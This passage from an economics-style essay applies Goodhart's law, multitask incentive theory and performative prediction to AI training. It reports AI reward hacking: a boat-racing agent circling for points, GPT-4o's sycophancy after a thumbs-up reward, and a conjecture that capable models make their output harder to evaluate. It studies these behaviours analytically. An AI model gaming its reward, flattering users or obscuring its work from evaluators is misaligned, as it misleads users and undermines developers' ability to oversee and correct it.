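The correlation between output and value falls from 1 to about 0.82, and the slope of the best-fitting line falls from 2 to about 1.04. The old equation now overestimates value by 1 on average. Fitting a new line removes that bias, but its predictions still typically miss a worker's true value by 0.6. The output figures can't reduce this error because they don't distinguish diligent workers from those who wanted the bonus. Lucas's sellers had the same trouble telling a local price rise from a general one.

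Bias and loss of information therefore do different kinds of damage. The best bonus is still 0.5, because a bonus affects only the people who respond to it. But an employer who promotes people by their output would now choose a less diligent worker who produces 2.33 over a more diligent one who produces 2.00, even though the more diligent worker's total contribution is 50% larger.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this loss of information in general. In their terms, a person's natural action is what she would do if nothing depended on it, and her gaming ability is how easily she can go beyond it. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. In the example, the correlation between output and diligence falls from 1 to 0.6, while the correlation between output and responsiveness to the bonus rises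 from 0 to 0.8.

### Relying on an indicator less than the data suggest

Re-estimating a relationship after behaviour has changed seems a natural response to the Lucas critique, but behaviour will change again if the decision-maker acts on the new estimate. Frankel and Kartik analyse this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019).

One of their applications is a college that awards scholarships by test score. It wants each award to match a student's preparation, but students also differ in gaming ability, which is how much they can raise their scores by studying to the test. They game more when the college puts more weight on the score. Suppose that preparation and gaming ability vary equally and independently. Before awards depend on the test, each extra point reflects a full point of preparation, so the college starts with a weight of 1. Once students respond, the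 data support a weight of only 0.5. If the college adopts that weight, students game less and the data support 0.8. The next adjustment brings the weight to 0.61, and further adjustments eventually settle it at 0.68.

| How the college sets the weight | Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the data from before the awards | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
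| Chooses the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The errors follow from Frankel and Kartik's formula and exclude any mistake in the overall average. In this case, trusting the original data produces as much error as ignoring the test. Re-estimating removes most of the error, but the college does best with a weight slightly below the 0.68 it settles on, because a small cut makes the scores more informative and barely affects how well the college uses the scores it has.

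The college then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though an analyst looking at its data would recommend 0.74, because raising the weight would bring the gaming back. Competition can make this restraint impossible, since a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that didn't.

The result requires people to differ in gaming ability. If every student gained the same amount from test preparation, the college could subtract that amount without losing accuracy. The advice can also reverse if the college values gaming ability enough, perhaps because students who are good at preparing for tests also do well in later courses. Frankel and Kartik count only the accuracy of the awards and leave out the time students waste on test preparation, which would be another reason for a low weight.

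### A test on job-training agencies

Researchers can test whether rewarding an indicator makes it less informative. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, propose comparing how closely an indicator follows the goal before and after it is rewarded. They applied the test to job training agencies under the US Job Training Partnership Act. The goal was to improve trainees' earning capacity, but the agencies earned budget awards for results such as the share of trainees in work.

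The awards originally depended on whether trainees had jobs when they left the programme. In the early 1990s, the government moved towards checking about three months later. Courty and Marschke found some evidence that these follow-up measures became worse guides to the goal once they affected awards, though Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe it as weak support.

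The evidence that agencies manipulated the original measure is much stronger. Courty and Marschke summarise it in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). An agency could wait up to 90 days after training ended before it recorded a trainee as having left. Agencies promptly recorded trainees who had jobs and delayed recording the others in case they found work. This raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

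At the end of the year, agencies could also choose whether to record unemployed trainees now or leave them for the next year. In an invented example, an agency needs a 60% employment rate for an award. It has recorded 100 leavers, and another 20 trainees have finished the course but are out of work. If 66 of the 100 have jobs, the agency can add 10 of the unemployed trainees and still reach 60%, so it saves the other 10 for next year. If only 55 have jobs, it has already missed the award and may as well record all 20 now. Courty and Marschke found that agencies doing very well or very badly did record unemployed trainees sooner.

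Part of this affected only the records, but some of it apparently harmed trainees. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less from the programme. Gains were also smaller at the agencies that manipulated their timing most. Comparing agencies by employment rate would therefore have misled an official about which ones helped people more, as well as about how many people had found work.

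The joint example shows that Courty and Marschke's test can miss distortion. When all workers respond equally, the correlation stays at 1 and the slope at 2, so the test detects nothing even though the bonus has drawn effort away from the second task. The test works only if agents respond differently. A third statistic, the covariance of indicator and goal, can help identify distortion that lowers the goal, provided incentives overall haven't weakened. When half the workers respond, the covariance rises from 0.5 to 0.72 because those who respond still produce slightly more value. If the second task were worth 3 per unit, responding would lower total value and the covariance would fall from 1 to 0.78.

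The test can also find distortion that isn't there. A firm may adopt an indicator because it has recently followed the goal unusually closely, in which case the correlation will probably fall afterwards even if nobody games the indicator. Sloof and van Praag therefore compared firms that adopted Economic Value Added with similar firms that didn't. This measure is roughly profit after tax minus a charge for the capital a firm uses, and most of the adopters began to pay executives by it in the mid-1990s. Its link with shareholders' returns weakened among adopters relative to the other firms, in a way that indicates gaming. Sloof and van Praag don't conclude that firms should abandon the measure, since the alternatives may be worse.

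Manipulation of job-training figures also continued after the government switched to later checks. Some agencies seem to have offered things like transport allowances to keep people in work until the follow-up date. Courty and Marschke describe the system's history as a cycle in which managers learned to game each set of measures and the federal agency then revised them. In a review, Barnow and Smith conclude that the performance standards did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings.

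### Who adjusts, and what stays fixed

Multitask theory describes agents who change their behavior because their reward depends on the indicator. The Lucas critique covers anyone whose decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, including people with no stake in the indicator. For example, a household that saves a temporary tax rebate makes the government's spending forecast wrong, but it gains nothing from the error.

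Both theories assume that some things more basic than behaviour stay fixed when behaviour changes, namely the agent's cost of effort and the value of each task in multitask theory, and tastes and technology in Lucas's work. A multitask model can therefore serve as the kind of structural model that Lucas wanted. In the joint example, a bonus of *a* gives the relationship value = 2 × t₁ − 2*a*, so the equation depends on the rule.

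The analyst can't learn this from the old records. On a fixed wage, every worker does equal amounts of both tasks whether the tasks are substitutes, complements or independent, so all three cases in the earlier table produce identical data. A small trial would help. If a bonus of 0.25 raises the first task by 0.33 and lowers the second by 0.17, each extra unit of the first displaces half a unit of the second, and she can forecast the effect of a bonus of 1. But she has to measure the second task during the trial, as the secret inspectors did in Fujian, and assume that the cost function keeps its shape at higher levels of effort.

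The two theories address different questions, so their advice differs. In multitask theory, the usual advice to the principal when tasks compete is to weaken the reward or measure more of the work. Lucas advises the forecaster to model the choices behind the data. A structural model of this kind may well support a stronger reward, as it would here if the tasks were complements. Weakening the reward does also reduce the old equation's error, because that error is 2a for each worker who responds.

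The joint example leaves out much of what concerned Lucas. The workers know the bonus and don't have to forecast anything, so the example is closer to Marschak's coffee tax than to inflation. Expectations would matter if workers thought the bonus was temporary, or feared that high output now would raise their target later.

### Disappointment when nobody responds

Some failures of indicators involve no change in behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the law into four types. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. In the causal type, the indicator and the goal move together, but changing one may not change the other. In the adversarial type, somebody games the indicator. The regressional type comes from the difference between the indicator and the goal, and the extremal type from a relationship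 that changes at extreme values.

The bias in the joint example is of the causal type, because diligence had produced the link between output and value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example in which long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long, but choosing answers for their length doesn't improve them. The job-training agencies are an example of the adversarial type. That type fits multitask theory less exactly, because a teacher who spends more time on the subject she is paid for isn't necessarily trying to fool anyone.

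Neither theory is needed to explain the regressional type. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height. Tall people tend to be better players, but a team chosen for height will be less exceptional in ability than in height, even though no one changed their height to be selected.

The same thing happens with teachers on a fixed salary. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in class scores, and both follow a bell curve. If a teacher's class scores 10 points above average, her skill accounts for only 5 of those points on average, and her next class will probably score lower. Weakening her incentives wouldn't help, because she has none, and modelling her choices wouldn't help, because they haven't changed. The school should instead expect her next class to score 5 points above average. If it knows nothing else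 about the teachers, it is still right to choose her over one with a lower score.

The extremal type can also occur without anyone responding to the target. Children who read for an hour a day may learn more than those who read for ten minutes, but if no child in the records reads for ten hours, the records don't show what ten hours would do. Lucas's warning about unfamiliar policies overlaps with this type, but here the relationship may just have a different shape outside the range of the data.

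When very large errors are common, stricter selection can pick worse candidates, as in the earlier case of the top-scoring schools. A rough calculation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests that selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation between indicator and goal is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%.

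## Training on a reward model as an incentive scheme

A developer who trains an AI model on a reward model is in much the same position as a school district that pays teachers by test scores. The developer is the principal, the model in training is the agent, and the reward model's score is the indicator.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, set out this comparison in detail. Economists have long accepted that people can rarely write a complete contract that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, courts can't verify every action, and drafting is expensive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons, so faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game,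 and it learned to steer in circles, hitting targets, and never finished the race.

They also apply multitask theory directly. Fetching coffee is really two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as one. The designer of a self-driving car can fairly easily reward a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but rewarding the car for making room for other drivers is hard. She may therefore have to reward speed less than she could, as a firm may have to pay a salesperson a lower commission to protect its reputation.

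Another of their suggestions builds on the idea of making the agent an owner. A social network could base its photo-tagging system's reward on the company's wider results, such as advertising revenue and bad publicity, as well as on correct tags. An offensive tag would then lower the system's reward even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But advertising revenue is also just an indicator, and rewarding it can do serious harm.

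### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how badly things can go for a person when an AI system's reward omits some of what she cares about. In the model, she cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute has a minimum level. She gives the system a reward that covers only some of the attributes, and the system pushes that reward towards its maximum.

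Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the reward further.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. For any level of welfare, however low, there is a set of possible states that are at least that good. Suppose this set is compact for every level of welfare, which here means roughly that changing the state far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Then optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings welfare down to the chosen level or below, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough floor. If the set is not compact for every level, the guarantee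 fails for some incomplete reward. Compactness follows, for instance, if the attributes don't interact and each adds less and less welfare per unit of resources as it grows, with the gain tending to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Welfare is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with illustrative starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1, diversity and well-being begin at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero.

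| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but welfare peaks midway and ends below where it began. The floor of zero keeps the loss small in this case. The theorem's much worse outcomes require something that can fall far below zero, such as a community's goodwill, which can turn into hostility.

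The strength of the incentive doesn't matter in this model. There is no penalty for moving away from the starting point, so the system maximizes even a tiny reward as far as it can, like the contractor who would stop taking care for a bonus of one cent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold every unrewarded attribute fixed, so that any gain in reward is a real gain, but this requires protecting attributes that the designers didn't list. Or the designers could keep updating the reward to cover whatever currently adds most to welfare per unit of resources. In the example, they would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop. Updating works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and leaves the designers free to change the reward.

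In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result about fixed rewards for outcomes, including learned rewards. Under their conditions, a capable enough agent produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Random behaviour is safe because it takes skill to do great damage. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes, as stopping midway does in the table. Their agent knows its environment and finds the best action for its reward, so the result is more a warning about very capable systems than a description of current ones.

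### The KL penalty as a cost of effort

Developers usually give the model a reason not to move too far from where it started. They subtract a KL penalty, a training cost that grows with the statistical distance between the trained model's outputs and the base model's. For each question, training then aims to maximise

average reward − k × KL distance from the base model

where k is the weight of the penalty. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the standard solution. The ideal trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

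base model's probability × exp(reward / k)

If one answer's reward is k higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 2.7.

This penalty can play the same part as the teacher's cost of effort. The following derivation is an illustration, since real answers don't fit it exactly. Suppose every answer to a question has two numerical features, detail and clarity, and that among the base model's answers they follow a bell curve with covariance matrix S. The reward is simply the amount of detail. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(detail/k) gives another bell curve of the same shape, with its average shifted by

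S × (1, 0) / k

For a shift of d₁ in detail and d₂ in clarity, and with each feature's variance set to 1 and a correlation of ρ, the penalty works out as

k (d₁² − 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

The penalty is a quadratic cost, like the teacher's. The change in her efforts was the change in her pay rates multiplied by the inverse of her cost function's matrix of second derivatives, and here that inverse is S/k. When the correlation is −0.5 and k is 0.75, the penalty is the same as her cost function, measured from her efforts on a flat salary. A reward of 1 per unit of detail then raises detail by 4/3 and lowers clarity by 2/3, just as paying her 1 per unit of basic skills raised her effort on basic skills by 4/3 and lowered her effort on the other kind of teaching by 2/3.

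The table shows the shifts for a k of 0.5.

| Correlation in the base model's answers | Change in detail (rewarded) | Change in clarity (unrewarded) | Relation between the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +2 | −1 | Substitutes |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | Independent |
| +0.5 | +2 | +1 | Complements |

Halving k doubles every shift, just as doubling the reward would. A large k therefore corresponds to a low-powered incentive. As k approaches zero, the shifts grow without bound, and only the limits of what is possible restrain the model, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

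A developer can estimate S by sampling the base model's answers and having people score them on both features, whereas a school district can't easily find out how much harder one kind of teaching makes another. Gibbons's warning that past correlation is a poor guide also applies differently here. A garage's revenue and its owner's goal can rise together because of a boom that has nothing to do with the mechanic's choices. But ideal training with a KL penalty only makes some of the base model's answers more common and others rarer, so raising the score also increases whatever already accompanies high scores in those answers.

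The correlation has to be among answers to the same question. If hard questions get longer and less accurate answers, that doesn't show whether longer answers to the same question are less accurate. The bell curve is also a strong assumption. In the table, only about one in 44 of the base model's answers has at least as much detail as the average answer after training, so a developer would have little data on whether the correlation still holds at that level of detail.

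Because of the pull towards the base model, rewarding exactly what users value may not be best. Wang, Lin and colleagues imagine a political question to which the base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. If the developer uses these values as rewards with a k of 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. With exaggerated rewards of 3 and 0, it rises to 69%.

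With only two answers, the developer could get the same result by keeping the true values and cutting k to a third, but with more answers the methods differ. Wang and colleagues cap the reward and prove that the best scheme sets a threshold for each question, giving the maximum reward to every answer above it and nothing to the rest. This is closer to a bonus for reaching a target than to Holmström and Milgrom's straight-line commission.

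### Is distortion inevitable?

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that it is a structural result of any finite evaluation, and that patching the reward can't eliminate it. Wang and Huang start from four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher should deny: quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, the model responds to evaluation, and its resources are finite. A fifth assumption covers models that use tools.

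In their model, the AI divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions of quality. Quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent there, with diminishing returns. The AI behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. An evaluated dimension has the weight

λ × (its weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (its true weight)

and an unevaluated one has only the second term. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which evaluation drives the AI's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's goals, which it has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 is that every unevaluated dimension then gets no more effort than it would under the best division of the budget, and usually less, so total value falls short of the best possible.

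Suppose two dimensions are equally important, but evaluation covers only the first, with a reward weight equal to its true weight. Let λ be ½, the effort budget be 10, and quality on each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it. The AI spends 8 on the first dimension and 2 on the second, which makes total value about 5% lower than the maximum, reached by spending 5 on each.

Their distortion index is a dimension's weight in the AI's behaviour divided by its true weight, which gives 1 and ½ in this example. They propose calculating it before releasing a model, to predict which qualities will suffer. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index predicts sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

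The index is useful for ranking dimensions. With a fixed budget, a dimension gains or loses effort depending on how its index compares with the others, so Wang and Huang are wrong to claim that an evaluated dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. If the reward weight in the example falls to 0.8, the first dimension's index is 0.9, yet it gets 7.6 units of effort when 5 would be best.

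Their assumptions also rule out complements. One dimension can gain effort only if another loses it, and effort on one never improves another. They acknowledge that qualities may improve together and argue that this would weaken the distortion without removing it, but they don't prove it. Even where their proposition holds, it compares the AI with an ideal, not with the same AI before training. In the last row of the table on detail and clarity, training on detail alone makes answers clearer too. Those answers are better than the ones before training, though a designer who could also reward clarity would do better still.

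The weight λ matters even more, because Wang and Huang assume that it exists and works the same way in every dimension. They suggest estimating it by comparing the AI's behaviour with and without evaluation, but until someone does, the size of the distortion is unknown.

### More tools, more things to check

Wang and Huang's fifth assumption is that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since an AI can misuse one tool's output in another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools add at least 55 dimensions (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and 100 tools add at least 5,050. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. This arithmetic is a good reason to worry about testing each tool only by itself.

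They then conclude that distortion keeps getting worse, but this doesn't follow from their model. If evaluation covered nothing, every weight would be the true weight times (1 − λ), so the AI would still divide its effort in the ideal proportions. In the table, λ is again ½ and returns again follow a square root, every dimension is equally important, and developers check each tool but no pairs of tools.

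| Tools | Dimensions | Share checked | Value lost if each check has its true weight | Value lost if the checks together carry the weight of all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 18% | 5% | 31% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2% | 1% | 73% |

Distortion worsens only if the reward remains a strong incentive as its coverage shrinks. This is an extra assumption, though it may well be realistic, since developers train hard on whatever they can measure.

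Counting dimensions also does not account for how much each one matters. If an interaction between two tools is worth only a tenth as much as the correct use of one tool, the 31% loss in the table falls to under 1%. The interactions could matter most in other settings, for example when one tool reads private files and another sends email.

In Wang and Huang's model, the designer's goal is a single number, so one overall rating is enough if it moves the AI in the right direction. As with the mechanic's commission, the loss depends on the angle between the reward and the goal. Wang and Huang reject an overall rating because it gives the AI only one direction in which to improve, but the difficulty is that the rater may not notice the interactions either.

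The last part of the paper's argument is a conjecture, for which it gives only a partial proof. Above some level of capability, an AI stops merely shifting effort between the dimensions of a fixed evaluation and also works to make its output harder to evaluate, so a more capable AI could leave its designer worse off. In the paper's basic model, an AI earns no reward for a dimension that nobody evaluates, so weakening the evaluation would reduce its reward. The conjecture therefore needs gaming to bring an additional reward, as when a rater gives full marks to a long argument that she can't follow.

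Other models allow more interaction between tasks. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) link the qualities of an AI model's output through limits on what it can produce, and compare these links to substitutes and complements in multitask theory. For instance, a model may be unable to avoid invented facts without getting worse in some other way. The paper also covers developers who give several copies of one model different instructions and combine the results, which resembles splitting a job between workers. A developer who wants a reference list with a particular balance of topics may be unable to get it from one copy with broad instructions, but able to assemble it from several. In a small test with OpenAI models, combining outputs produced lists that a single copy could not.

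### A reward for pleasing users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began reverting to an earlier version on 28 April.

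The update included several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The KL illustration shows how this could happen even if a developer leaves the primary reward unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frankness and agreeableness have a correlation of −0.5 among the base model's answers and that k is 0.5. Relative to the base model, rewarding frankness alone raises it by 2 and lowers agreeableness by 1. If the developer adds an equal reward for agreeableness, both end up 1 above the base model, so the gain in frankness is halved.

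OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. Its standard tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged the model in that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that pleased users too much. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will block a release because of testers' judgments like these, even when the metrics look good. Economists make the same argument for evaluating employees subjectively.

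The episode fits multitask theory well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward because OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. To measure the reward's effect, an outsider would need to compare versions of the same model trained with and without the ratings.

### Checkable and open-ended work

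Developers can reward work easily and accurately when a computer can check it, as with mathematics and much programming. If such rewards drew effort away from other tasks, models should fall behind on open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see rapid progress on tasks with checkable results and a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones.

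In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, it mostly added caveats. A different model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

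Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some failures also don't fit the explanation that training neglects whatever is hard to check. The agent broke strict page limits, which a computer can easily check, and left more than half its budget unspent.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the research group METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

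Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that models can be worse at some tasks and still improve at them. On a benchmark that compares how models and experts score philosophical and other conceptual arguments, models have improved steadily for three years and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. The best OpenAI model completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026 and about 16% in November. Todd thinks that tasks vary in how checkable they are, and that skills models learn on checkable tasks carry over to others.

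In multitask theory's terms, Todd claims that the tasks are complements. His evidence counts against the idea that open-ended work is getting worse, but it doesn't establish why that work is improving. Developers keep increasing the total amount of training, so both kinds of work could improve even if they compete, just as a teacher who worked twice as many hours could do more of everything. The chasm is equally weak evidence that the tasks are substitutes, because open-ended work may simply be harder to learn. A developer could test whether the tasks are complements or substitutes by training copies of one base model with different amounts of checkable work, keeping everything else the same, and having people grade the copies' open-ended work.

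### Where the analogy fails

A school district has to compensate a teacher for the burden of extra effort, which is partly why the best pay for test scores was 0.5 in the earlier example. The KL penalty has the same mathematical form as that burden, but nobody bears it, and the model is paid no wage. If detail and clarity are equally valuable and have a correlation of −0.5, total value rises by half a unit for every unit of 1/k, so the illustration gives the developer no reason to stop lowering k. In practice developers stop because extreme answers can become incoherent, or because the score stops tracking quality, as experiments on overoptimisation have found. Developers therefore can't use equation (7) to choose k.

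Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noticed a related difference. Human agents have interests of their own, whereas an AI's designer sets its goal. They argue that a conflict between designer and AI still arises once the AI is trained on a reward that differs from what the designer wants. This is a good reason to carry over the theory's account of how effort shifts between tasks, but not its account of how much to pay.

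The model is also not averse to risk. Noise in a test makes a teacher's income uncertain, so her district should pay her less per point. Random noise in a reward slows training, and a developer can average it out with more samples. But many of a reward model's errors repeat, unlike a teacher's luck with the test, which changes every year. A reward model that overrates an answer will overrate it every time, so training can reinforce that answer.

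A teacher chooses how to respond to a bonus and can work out how to raise scores before she tries anything. A model doesn't choose how training changes it. Training on a reward model mostly builds on what the model already does at least occasionally, although a model that could reason about its own evaluation would be more like the teacher. A teacher can also go back to her old lessons the day after the district ends its bonus, whereas a trained model keeps the behavior it learned after the rewards stop, which is why OpenAI had to bring back an earlier version.

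Human contracts include unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in her way, she walks around it, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. Language models are probably somewhere in between, since they learn from human writing, which is full of such norms. If so, a KL penalty helps preserve norms that the reward leaves out.

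Finally, a developer can often compute how a reward model responds to each feature of an answer, as Wang and Huang point out. A school district can't calculate in advance how each kind of teaching will affect a test score. The developer's calculation shows what the reward favours, but not what the developer ought to want, and it can't uncover features that nobody has thought to examine. Developers can also start again from the same base model with a different reward and compare the results, which no school district can do with its teachers.

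## Acting on a learned relationship

In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used parish records from Breslau to estimate how likely people were to die at each age. His table has 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, so a 40-year-old had about a 2% chance of dying within the year. Halley didn't need to know the causes of death to make this estimate. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, treat his table as an early case of the idea behind machine learning, that unknown outcomes often follow patterns in past observations. The table was a sound basis for pricing life annuities, partly because using it would not change how long anyone lived.

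Many predictions affect the people they describe. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a school that uses machine learning to choose students. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so a model fitted to past students would give it weight. Once parents know this, they can buy books to improve their child's chance of admission, even if nobody reads them.

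The fitted model is a reduced-form relationship, because it describes homes where nobody bought books to impress a school. Developers usually check a model on data they held back from training, but those data come from the same homes, so they can't show whether the model will still work once families buy books for that reason. El-Mhamdi and Hoang object for the same reason to all testing on fixed datasets when using an algorithm will change the conditions it works in.

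Parents who buy books change the data by responding to the model. The data can also change without anyone responding. For example, when developers train an AI model against a reward model, the AI model starts to produce answers unlike the ones people rated.

### Publishing a rule that people can game

Hardt and colleagues describe strategic classification as a two-player game. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may change her data before the Jury applies it. She does so if acceptance is worth more to her than the change costs. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original data.

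Suppose a school wants children whose homes originally had more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 60 books to every family. If the school asks for 100 books, every family with more than 40 will buy enough to qualify. If it asks for 160, only families that began with more than 100 will do so, and the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But a family with 101 books now has to buy 59 more to get a place the school meant to offer it anyway, and the Jury's score doesn't include this waste.

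The best rule is easy to find here because the cost of reaching 160 books depends only on how many a family already owns. With more general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large problems. Finding a rule that no small change would improve, a weaker goal, is also hard in general, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026).

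Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers altered their posts only a little and the method's assumptions about how hard posts were to alter were partly wrong. However, the researchers calculated the spammers' responses rather than observing them.

The economists Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart analysed a similar problem, in which a regulator fits a model to past data and then applies it to people who can manipulate their inputs to get a better decision. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes this work as an attempt to make machine learning robust to the Lucas critique.

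If manipulation raises every score by the same amount, the regulator can subtract that amount, as in Frankel and Kartik's scholarship example. If people inflate an input by a percentage, the weight on that input has to change. Suppose a bank's applicants inflate an input by 50% when its weight is 1, and that percentage falls in proportion to the weight. Dividing the weight by 1.5 gives 0.67, but this overcorrects, because applicants inflate less when the weight is lower. The right weight is 0.73. The bank can calculate it only if it knows how applicants would respond to weights it has never used.

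### When retraining settles

Organisations rarely know this, so they usually publish a model, wait for new data and refit the model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked when this process stabilises. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after publication (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

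Whether an app can find that forecast by repeating the last journey time depends on how strongly drivers respond. Suppose a journey takes 60 minutes minus half of the forecast time, because a longer forecast sends more drivers elsewhere. The app's forecasts then gradually approach the correct one, 40 minutes, just as Muth's coffee growers would have approached the right price by planting for last year's. If drivers respond three times as strongly, the correct forecast is 24 minutes, but the app's forecasts get further from it each time. Starting at 30, they go to 15, then 37.5, then 3.75.

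Perdomo and colleagues' theorem gives a general condition. It uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the furthest that the data can move per unit of change in the model's parameters.
- γ is the least curvature of the model's error, so a large γ means that error rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the data or the parameters change.

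Repeated retraining converges on a single rule if

ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ. For the app, which minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.5 in the version that settles and 1.5 in the one that doesn't.

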